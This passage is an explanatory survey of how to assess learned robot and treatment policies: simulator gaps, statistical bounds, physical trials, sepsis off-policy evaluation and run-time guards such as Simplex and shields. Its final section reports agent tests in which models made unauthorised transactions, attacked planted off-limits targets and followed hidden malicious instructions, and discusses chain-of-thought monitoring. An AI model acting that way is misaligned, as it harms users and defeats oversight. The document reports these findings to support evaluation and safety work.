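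A simulator's prediction error may be a poor guide to the quality of the policies trained in it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Training the network to predict one step ahead gave better one-step predictions than training it on longer runs, but the errors after two seconds were 2.6 times as large. Singh also trained 18 copies of the published simulator a little further on new data. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed in a separate physics model. In a secondary test, Singh took a policy already known to walk and ran it in each simulator, which ranked the simulators well. Singh worked alone and tested one robot design and one gait, without hardware, so the result is mainly a warning against trusting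 prediction error.

A proof needs a bound on the gap between simulation and reality in every state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses data to estimate such a bound for the average next state, with a stated confidence. An assessor could use it to set the size of the disturbances in a reachability proof. The method assumes a limit on how fast behaviour changes between states, and a wheel that suddenly loses its grip could break that assumption.

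### Adding a few real runs to many simulated ones

Paired runs measure the gap directly. The assessor sets up the same delivery in the hospital and in the simulator, with the beds and doors in the same places, and compares the results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the pairs to correct a much larger batch of simulated runs. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

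success rate ≈ (average simulated result) + (average of real − simulated over the pairs)

Suppose 95% of 10,000 simulated deliveries arrive on time. In 60 paired deliveries, 57 arrive on time in the simulator and 51 in the hospital. The correction is minus 10 percentage points, so the estimated on-time rate in the hospital is 85%.

The simulated runs help only if real and simulated results tend to rise and fall together. If both vary by the same amount, their correlation has to exceed 0.5, or the correction adds more noise than the simulated runs remove. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms that picked up toy kitchen items. It saved over 25% of real trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20% at 0.59 and none at −0.05. The last two results came from the same policy, but the tests behind the −0.05 figure left out one starting position, so a simulator that helps with one set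 of tests may not help with a similar set. The policies had learned from human demonstrations instead of RL, but the statistics don't depend on how a policy learned.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid the need for pairs. Before each real run, a bank of simulators helps set a bet against every candidate value μ of the true average. The wealth from betting against μ changes as follows:

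Mₜ(μ) = Mₜ₋₁(μ) × [1 + λₜ(μ)(yₜ − μ)]

Here yₜ is the real result and λₜ is the stake. If μ is the true average, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the method discards any μ for which the wealth reaches that level. The interval remains valid even with a bad simulator, though it is wider than with a good one, which lets the method discard wrong values sooner. The assessor can also look at the result after every run, which the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of existing methods, or 32% narrower with 30 real runs or fewer.

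These savings disappear at the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000. When every real delivery is clean, the largest permitted stake multiplies the wealth against a failure rate μ by 1/(1 − μ) per delivery. The wealth then takes about 30,000 real deliveries to reach 20, the same number as in the clean-record formula. Sixty pairs that all agree are also too few for this limit, since the simulator and the hospital could still disagree in one delivery in 20.

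An assessor who wants to use fewer real runs has to assume a limit on the gap. Chen and Weng describe an earlier method, by Vincent and colleagues, that does this. For the hospital, however, that limit would have to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, and someone would have to justify it.

### What randomising the simulator covers

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator. At the start of each episode, the simulator might pick the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the sensor delay at random from set ranges. A policy that works across these ranges depends less on any one setting matching the real robot and its surroundings.

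*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states the usual condition that the true values lie within the randomised ranges. But the ranges cover only what somebody thought to vary. Varying friction and weight, for example, does not turn a wooden door into a glass one. Random draws also seldom combine extremes. With 12 independent quantities, the chance that all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is 1 in a trillion. But a real robot may well have worn tyres, a weak battery and a misaligned sensor at the same time, because all three come with age.

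Wider ranges aren't always better, because a policy that must cope with more varied conditions may become too cautious. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's forward speed was off by 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also found that broader ranges sometimes reduced performance. In one task, a narrow range worked well even though the test conditions lay outside it. Range width is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy will transfer.

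Averaging over the versions can also hide unsafe behavior. Suppose the safety budget is 10 points per delivery, and the robot uses 2 on dry floors and 14 on wet ones. If half the simulated floors are wet, the average is 8 and the policy passes. In a ward where the floors are always wet, the robot uses 14 points per delivery and exceeds the budget.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, saw this kind of failure on a model racing car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation met the safety limit in simulation and broke it by a wide margin on the real machines. As and colleagues also proved a bound on the real cost:

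real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average gap per step

L measures how sharply future costs change between nearby states. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a tiny gap between the test environment and the real world at each step can use up the safety budget.

Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty during training wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states. Policies trained this way kept within the limit on both machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the four-legged robot. But these differences are only a proxy for the gap between simulation and reality. If every version of the simulator omits glass doors, their predictions will match, and the penalty will be zero even where the robot could hit one.

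### Combining proofs with frequencies

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, made an early attempt to turn proofs into a failure probability. Their method has two levels. At the local level, a reachability tool takes a small set of starting states, allows for sensor error and checks whether any trajectory could end in a crash. At the global level, the method weights each set by how often the robot starts there:

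failure probability ≈ Σᵢ (share of episodes starting in set i) × (1 − probability of safety from set i)

Suppose 95% of the delivery robot's trips start from places where the tool proves safety. For the other 5%, the reachable set touches a wall, so the method counts them all as failures. It reports a 5% failure rate, although the true rate may be much lower.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to an underwater robot docking in a cage, using 500 starting states. Their improved tool took about 6.7 seconds per calculation, compared with 129 seconds for the original. The original's errors also grew so fast that almost every starting set looked unsafe. As expected, the estimated failure probability was higher than the estimate from ordinary simulated runs.

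The method requires a complete model of the environment, so its results may not hold where that model differs from the real world. To avoid damaging the robot, the team started the physical runs only from points that the tool had declared safe. Those runs could have exposed a false safety proof, but they couldn't show whether the failure estimate was right. Even if all 500 sampled starting states had passed, up to 0.6% of starts could still have been unsafe at 95% confidence.

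### What physical trials have shown

Physical trials give the most direct evidence about the gap. The table gives the highest failure rate consistent with each record at 95% confidence, calculated with the clean-record and Clopper–Pearson formulas.

| Trial | Record | Who could intervene | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A air combat, 2022–23 | 21 flights | safety pilots on board | 13% per flight, if every flight was clean |
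| Swift racing drone | 8 of 25 races lost through collisions | nobody steered it during a race | 50% per race |
| Traffic-smoothing cars, 2022 | 100 cars on a public highway | a driver in every car | one crash per 17,000 miles, if each car drove 500 clean miles |
| Bicycle robot, ramp and stairs | 2 falls in 10 runs | an operator could order it to stop and balance | 51% per run |
| Bicycle robot, indoor circuit | 130 laps without a fall | as above | 2.3% per lap, if laps are independent |

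DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the X-62A flights after learned agents had won simulated dogfights in 2020. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes flights against simulated opponents, and in September 2023 the aircraft also flew against a crewed F-16. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during those dogfights. It also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights therefore tested a series of versions, and the 13% in the table would hold only if the policy had stayed the same. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, so the flights provide little evidence about perception. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests in September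 2024 that evaluated a run-time guard instead of a learned policy, with a human pilot at the controls.

Swift, a drone-racing system, is the best evidence that engineers can close much of the gap between simulation and reality for one machine in one place. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported that it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had flown the real drone, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulator for further training. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions, at a competition in Abu Dhabi. However, taking risks can help win races, and Swift's collision rate would be unacceptable in a hospital.

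The highway trial was held near Nashville in November 2022. A policy trained on recorded traffic from the same road adjusted the settings of each car's adaptive cruise control to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The research team later reported a trend towards 15–20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. But the factory cruise control still kept each car's distance from the one in front, and the driver could brake at any time. A crash-free record would therefore reflect the policy, the cruise control and the driver together. The table's mileage is also an assumption. Even if it is right, a crash-free record over that distance could not rule out a crash rate about 30 times the reported human rate of roughly one crash per 530,000 miles.

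The bicycle robot provides a rare comparison of one policy on the same course in simulation and reality. It succeeded in 99% of simulated runs but only 8 of 10 real ones. If the real success rate were also 99%, two or more falls in ten runs would happen only 0.4% of the time, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The ten real runs came on the last day of testing, after months of adjustments to the policy and the track, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

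The robot did worse outdoors. Six runs together covered a mountain-bike trail of nearly a kilometre, but Jenelten and colleagues selected them from 79. They analysed 67 failures from three of the four days:

- In 23, the robot left the trail.
- In 20, a wheel slipped on dry gravel.
- In 14, the robot hit something too narrow to appear on its height map.
- In ten, it misread the path, for example by treating tall grass as a solid wall.

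The typical run on the real trail covered 74 metres. If failure were equally likely at every metre, the robot would get through 36 metres about 71% of the time. It got through simulated trails of that length 91–99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the real trail differed from the simulated ones.

An assessor reading a trial report should ask for every run of the frozen version, including abandoned ones. Each human intervention should count as a failure unless a replay shows that the policy would have recovered, because otherwise the trial measures the safety driver's performance.

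### Judging a treatment policy from old records

In medicine, a policy might choose drug doses for patients in intensive care. No trusted simulator of such patients exists, and a hospital can't try doses at random because patients could die. Developers instead use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what clinicians did to estimate how a new policy would perform.

The usual estimator is importance sampling, as in the rare-failure tests, except that here the patients stay fixed and the policy changes. Let b(a|s) be the probability that clinicians chose treatment a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new policy would choose it. The weight of patient i's record is the product over all decisions:

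wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

The probabilities of how the patient's body responds appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This is why the method needs no simulator. With Gᵢ as the patient's outcome, the estimated value of the policy is:

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted records would carry about as much information:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

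Three records with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of only 1.5.

Long treatments greatly reduce this number. Suppose each patient needs 20 yes-or-no decisions, clinicians choose each option half the time, and the new policy always makes a definite choice. The probability that a record matches the policy on all 20 decisions is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and every other record has a weight of 0. Among 100,000 patients, the chance of finding at least one match is 9%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes. With a single match, though, the estimated value of the policy is just that patient's outcome.

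Many more records match a policy that is close to current practice. If clinicians agree with the policy 90% of the time at each decision, about 12% of the records match it throughout. Other estimators fill in missing outcomes with a model of how patients respond. This model is effectively a simulator, and the estimates depend partly on it.

All these methods also assume that the records contain everything that influenced the clinicians. Suppose half the patients look very ill, but the records don't show which ones. A drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among patients who look very ill, and from 10% to 5% among the rest. Doctors give it to 90% of the very ill and 10% of the others. In the records, 27.5% of treated patients die, compared with 13% of untreated ones. An evaluation based on these records would favour a policy that withholds the drug, even though the drug reduces deaths in both groups.

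### The sepsis "AI Clinician"

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends both doses every four hours. They trained it on records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients and tested it on about 79,000 admissions from a separate database. It used a table of 750 patient states instead of a deep network, but deep RL policies for sepsis face the same evaluation problem.

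The team estimated that the policy had a higher value than the clinicians' treatment decisions. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received the doses it recommended.

Critics questioned whether the records could support this. Jeter and colleagues disputed the claim that the policy was optimal after examining the treatment it suggested for individual patients. In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for RL in healthcare that warned about hidden influences on clinicians' choices and small effective sample sizes. The lower death rate among matching patients is weak evidence because, as in the drug example, those patients may have been easier to treat.

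The AI Clinician's developers published a more detailed account of their method in 2019. Festor and colleagues, including some of the original developers, offered a stronger defence in 2022. They defined four hazardous treatment scenarios and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than human clinicians in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining with safety constraints in the reward improved it further. This check compares single decisions with rules that doctors wrote, so it doesn't need matching records. The results are evidence that the policy avoids known mistakes, but not that it would save lives.

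Later work has made the estimates of benefit look less reliable. In 2024, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. RL methods ranked differently depending on the evaluation measure and the problem setup, and random policies sometimes outperformed them.

Some researchers now ask narrower questions. In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues used RL to study when to start one drug, vasopressin, in septic shock. Their rule would have given it to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it from clinicians. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were about 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule. Far more patient records match a rule for one decision about one drug than a policy that makes 20 decisions about two drugs, but unrecorded differences between patients could still explain the lower odds of death.

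Tests on current patients remain small. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested an RL system that set insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could still plausibly be as high as 17%. The trial also had no comparison group. A randomised trial could deal with hidden differences between patients, because chance would decide who receives the policy's treatment.

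### What would let simulated results count

Testing the hospital robot on 30,000 real deliveries is feasible. A fleet that makes 1,000 a day would finish in a month, with porters alongside to prevent injuries. For aircraft, and for any failure that people can't safely allow to happen, verification has to rely more on simulation. That requires a bound on the gap between simulation and reality in the rare situations where failures occur. Close agreement in an empty corridor is little evidence of close agreement in a crowded doorway, and a policy that exploits the simulator will spend its time in situations where the simulator's errors favour it.

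Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing real tests where the simulator is likely to be most wrong, instead of at random. The assessor would then have to weight the results, as in importance sampling, to keep the estimate valid. Developers could also test simulators on older policies whose real failure rates are known. A simulator that reproduced those failures, including ones its builders hadn't seen, would deserve more trust than one that only predicted the robot's next position accurately. Singh's result with a known walking policy gives some support to this approach, but nobody has shown that it works for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

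For evaluating treatment policies, better records are a higher priority than better estimators. If hospitals recorded why a doctor chose a dose, fewer influences on that choice would be missing from the data. Where doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, a trial could assign one at random at each decision and record the probability. Researchers could then use those records to evaluate later policies without having to estimate b, the probability that the patient would be given that dose. Over 20 decisions in a row, though, very few patients would have received every dose that a new policy would choose.

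## Guarding the policy in use

An assessor who can't prove a policy safe can instead limit what the policy can do. A run-time guard is a separate component that checks the policy's actions during use and replaces unsafe ones. The policy controls the robot only while a simpler controller, which engineers can verify, could still prevent a failure.

Such guards already protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This kind of system can also guard a neural network, because it doesn't need to know how the pilot makes decisions.

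### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design, called Simplex, has a high-performance controller (here the frozen policy), a backup controller, and a monitor with a rule for switching between the two controllers. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup doesn't have to do the policy's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so the delivery robot's backup could simply brake.

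The backup must take over while it can still help. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can prevent a failure. Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops in v²/2 metres. Allowing 3 centimetres for laser error and 10 for the hospital's required clearance, a state with an obstacle d metres ahead is recoverable if

d ≥ v²/2 + 0.13

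At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 63 centimetres to stop. A policy could obey the 30-centimetre rule at that speed and still hit a bed, because the rule lets the robot keep going forward until it is too close to stop.

The monitor also has to act one step early. If it checks ten times a second, the robot covers 10 centimetres between checks. A monitor that waited for the robot to leave the recoverable set might accept a reading of 68 centimetres, see 58 at the next check, and stop the robot about 8 centimetres from the bed. The rule should therefore look ahead:

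action = the policy's action, if the next state is recoverable; otherwise the backup's action

At full speed, the backup then takes over at any reading below 73 centimetres. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it always stays in the set of recoverable states, for the same reason that a barrier function works. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses this kind of rule, with a learned function marking the recoverable states.

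### What the assessor has to verify

This argument holds for any policy, however badly trained. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, which would suit a hospital that receives monthly updates. The assessor has to establish four things instead:

- The backup brings the robot to a safe stop from every recoverable state, on the most slippery floor and with the heaviest load that the approval allows. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stopping distance at full speed doubles to a metre, and braking at 73 centimetres is too late.
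- The monitor's version of the recoverable set contains no state from which the backup would fail. A set that is too small only causes unnecessary stops.
- The switch comes early enough, whatever the policy does before the next check and however long the brakes take to respond.
- The monitor applies the rule correctly and on time, using accurate readings, and no fault in the policy's software can block it.

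Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a guard for a neural network that balances a real pendulum. They approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, the states x for which xᵀPx < 1 for a fixed matrix P. The backup takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1, and the network resumes control when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. The network and the monitor run in isolated parts of the same chip, and the monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. The slowest of 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle.

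To check the ellipsoid, Nesti and colleagues sampled its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unrecoverable states, but acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also left out the look-ahead step, partly to reduce computing time and partly because the failure it prevents had never occurred in their experiments. An assessor shouldn't accept the second reason, because the guard was supposed to provide a proof rather than rely on the absence of failures in past experiments.

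Better tools exist for some of these checks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes software that derives the monitor's formula from a proof about the car's motion and generates code with provably correct arithmetic. When a system's recoverable set is too complicated to compute beforehand, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state at every step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery manoeuvre gets longer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with run-time checks. In its case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

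According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional Simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over. A delivery robot that stopped for its first visitor would therefore stay stopped. Phan and colleagues add a way to switch back to the network, and they also retrain the network after an intervention. An assessor approving a frozen policy should allow the switch back but disable the retraining.

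### Shields as tables of permitted actions

Most of the computation for a shield happens before deployment. In its basic form, a shield is a table listing, for each state, the actions that let the system stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines these actions through a game between the controller and its environment. A program first marks every collision state as lost. It then also marks as lost any state in which every action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The shield permits only actions that can't lead to a lost state.

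Suppose the robot moves 0, 1 or 2 squares per step and can change its speed by one square per step. At speed 2 with no free squares ahead, it will crash, because even braking carries it one square into the wall. At speed 1 with two free squares ahead, the shield therefore blocks it from speeding up, even though that move would end just short of the wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield before the policy removes forbidden actions from the list, and the robot takes the best-scoring action that remains. A shield after the policy replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Both assume a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically, but for grid worlds whose rules the software already contains. Marzari and colleagues observe that researchers have demonstrated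 shielding mainly in small, discrete settings. A full model of a ward with ten people would be far too large.

The usual reply is that a shield needs to model only what affects safety, which for braking might be the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and a limit on how fast people walk. But a simple model makes the shield cautious. A person approaching at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres during one control step and a second of braking, so the robot would have to start braking at 2.4 metres instead of 73 centimetres. Halving its speed would reduce this to 1.2 metres. Since people can walk into a stationary robot, the hospital would have to apply its clearance rule only while the robot is moving.

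### Shielding only where the proof fails

Running a shield at every step can be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and studied the best five for each. In Particle World, a simple two-dimensional task, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. A full shield eliminated collisions in further tests, but it overrode 5.3% to 11% of actions and multiplied computing time by 31 to 40.

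Because the policies usually chose safe actions anyway, Corsi and colleagues proposed calling the shield only where nobody could prove that:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method for enumerating safe regions, divides the possible inputs into boxes and labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou, an exact verifier, checks every box labelled safe and relabels those where it finds a counterexample.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may take in some safe inputs, which costs time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.
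4. A solver can compress the boxes into a logical formula. The timed tests omitted this step because it made them slightly slower.
5. In use, the software calls the shield only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

| Task | Share of steps with the shield active | Computing time, full shield | Computing time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times the unshielded time | 13–22 times |
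| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The guarantee for Mapless Navigation is only probabilistic because the team skipped the exact check in step 2, which took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World. Unlike an ordinary guard, this one depends on the network's weights, so the hospital would have to repeat the analysis for every update. The saving may not be worth it for a slow robot. If its policy takes 0.1 milliseconds to choose an action, a 40-fold increase raises that to 4 milliseconds, which fits easily within a 100-millisecond step but would fill the pendulum's entire cycle.

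*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the method to robots that use large vision and language models. The large model interprets the task and passes a short list of numbers to a network with two layers of 32 units. This small network also receives simple safety readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. The verifier checks the small network for every list the large model could send, so a misread image can't invalidate the result. The table shows the results in simulation.

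| Task | Inputs certified safe | Actions overridden | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

With the pretrained model, overriding about one action in 90 cut the success rate by 12 percentage points, so a low intervention rate doesn't rule out a large loss of performance. The certified share doesn't predict interventions well because, like coverage, it measures only volume.

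The certification aimed for at most 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. The hospital can't convert that into a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 deliveries without knowing how often the robot enters the unsafe part of that volume. In 18 runs on a physical robot, the shielded policy had no collisions and the unshielded one collided in 27.8%, while both succeeded in 61.1%. The shield looks useful, but 18 runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of 15%.

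### What interventions do to the policy

A guard can put the policy in situations that didn't occur in training. Suppose the backup stops the robot 70 centimetres from a bed. The policy, trained without a guard, may keep choosing "forward" until time runs out, so that the medicine isn't delivered, although nobody gets hurt.

One remedy is to train the policy with the filter switched on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) found that leaving the filter out of training reduced the return and slightly reduced safety. A frozen policy can't be retrained, so the assessor can only test it together with the filter and count every stuck delivery as a failure.

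*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares a shield with its own repair method on 12 combinations of task and obstacle. The shield intervened between 241 and 5,789 times per 200 runs, or about 1 to 29 times per run. It earned a lower average reward than repair in all 12 cases, but it succeeded in every run in ten of them and in 97% and 99% of runs in the other two. These figures don't show how much reward the policy would have earned without the shield.

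Mathematical bounds on the loss are less useful than measurements. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the limit

loss ≤ ηΔ / (1 − γ)

where η is the chance of an intervention at each step, Δ is the largest difference in reward at one step, and γ is the discount factor. The proof counts a difference only at the steps where the shield intervenes. Stopping the delivery robot in a doorway changes no reward at that step, yet it can cost the whole delivery later. Corsi, Kim and Fox's bound includes later effects, but for Playground it permits a loss of at least three times the maximum return, so it rules out nothing.

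If a policy needs frequent intervention, the supplier could repair it instead. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes a simulated car controller that showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs but failed verification. Changing its action in 39 small regions of the state space allowed it to pass. The verifier's bounds were loose, so some of those regions may already have been safe. The method has been demonstrated only on systems with few dimensions.

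### Tasks without a safe stop, and sensors that fail together

Braking is a poor backup for an aircraft in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe alternatives, such as a safe circling path for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The pendulum's backup has to keep balancing it. In each case, the backup must reach a condition that it can maintain, and this requirement shrinks the recoverable set. If the delivery robot brakes in front of a fire door, it avoids a collision but may block an escape route, so its backup also needs a verified way to move clear.

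Wrong sensor data is harder to handle because the guard may never detect the problem. The false laser readings at the hospital's glass doors, for example, would mislead both the policy and the monitor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a common-cause failure. Isolating their software doesn't prevent it if both use the same readings.

A separate ultrasonic sensor could detect the glass. If each sensor missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss only one obstacle in a million. But two sensors mounted at knee height would both miss a cable on the floor, so the assessor has to test them on the same difficult objects instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

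### When an unverified policy can be approved

A guard can support approval if it covers every safety requirement the policy could break, its readings don't fail whenever the policy's do, and the assessor has verified the four claims above for the whole operational design domain. The assessor then doesn't have to prove that the policy's network meets those requirements, but still has to count completed deliveries with the guard switched on.

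For hazards that a proof can't settle, such as sensor errors, the assessor can split the hospital's limit into two rates that are multiplied together. If the policy needs the guard in at most 1 delivery in 100, and the guard fails in at most 1 in 100 of those cases, the combined failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. About 370 deliveries in which the policy never needs the guard, and 370 staged emergencies in which the guard never fails, would support both figures with 95% confidence overall. Testing the combined system directly would take 30,000 deliveries without a failure.

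The shortcut works only if the staged emergencies resemble the ones the policy causes, including those in which the sensors are wrong. Somebody must also monitor the first 370 deliveries independently, because the guard's log won't show obstacles that the guard misses. Finally, the policy must already be fairly safe. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guard doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller, and the arithmetic supports this. If the policy needed rescuing on every delivery, the guard could fail in no more than one of every 10,000 emergencies.

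## When the frozen policy is a language-model agent

A guard works when engineers can describe the unsafe states and verify a backup. Both are harder to do for a language-model agent. Such an agent is a large neural network that writes text, including commands that software carries out, such as to run a program or send an email. Developers first train the network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs, such as code that passes a set of tests, more probable.

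### A policy that reads and writes text

Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks an agent to reorder medicines that are running low. At each step, the network receives the context, which contains the request, any standing instructions, and everything the agent has written and received so far. It outputs a probability for each possible next token (a short piece of text), and software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. When the tokens form a command, the software runs it and adds the reply to the context. This is a closed loop with fixed weights, and one completed order is an episode.

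The delivery robot's policy has 18 inputs, whereas a language-model agent given 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts. The agent's tasks are also open-ended, because the same weights can order medicines, rewrite a spreadsheet or answer a supplier's complaint.

A change to the context can matter as much as a change to the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces designed to lead agents into mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When its context included a written policy on when to ask for approval, the figure fell to 7.4%. An assessor therefore has to freeze the standing instructions, tools and sampling settings along with the weights. Any notes the agent keeps between tasks need the same care as the hidden state of a robot's recurrent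 policy.

### Which of the earlier steps still apply

An assessor can still write narrow rules for an agent. For example, a short program can check the log of commands against the rule "Never pay without a recorded approval." But the assessor cannot write a full specification, because it would have to define what the user would have authorised in any situation.

OpenAI instead labels misaligned behaviour in simulated use of Astra by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. Errors in such judgements matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000. If one run in 10,000 contains a violation, the grader raises about 11 false alarms for every violation it catches. People can review the alarms, but they won't see the violations the grader missed.

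Sampling carries over in part to language-model agents. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 tasks from employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. These tasks are much closer to a random sample of real use than invented test scenarios are. If a given kind of failure had appeared in none of the 54,000, the clean-record formula would put its rate below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the runs were independent and the grader missed nothing. Astra did receive flags, though about 53% fewer serious ones than Sol on matched tasks. OpenAI cautions that outside customers use the model differently from its employees.

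Searching for failures also works well on language-model agents, because another language model can write the attacks. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27.0% for Sol. In separate tests of harmful requests, an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half the prompts. This guards against the problem seen with the Go programs, where defences stopped old attacks but not new ones.

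OpenAI also gave agents extremely hard security puzzles and planted easier, off-limits targets in the surrounding software. Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Current methods for proving properties of a network can't handle language models at their present scale, since even tiny transformers are hard to verify. A much faster verifier would still need a precise description of the inputs to cover, and nobody can write a formula for "every document that might mislead the agent". Robot designers can put a small, verified network between a large model and the wheels, but the pharmacy agent's commands are themselves free text.

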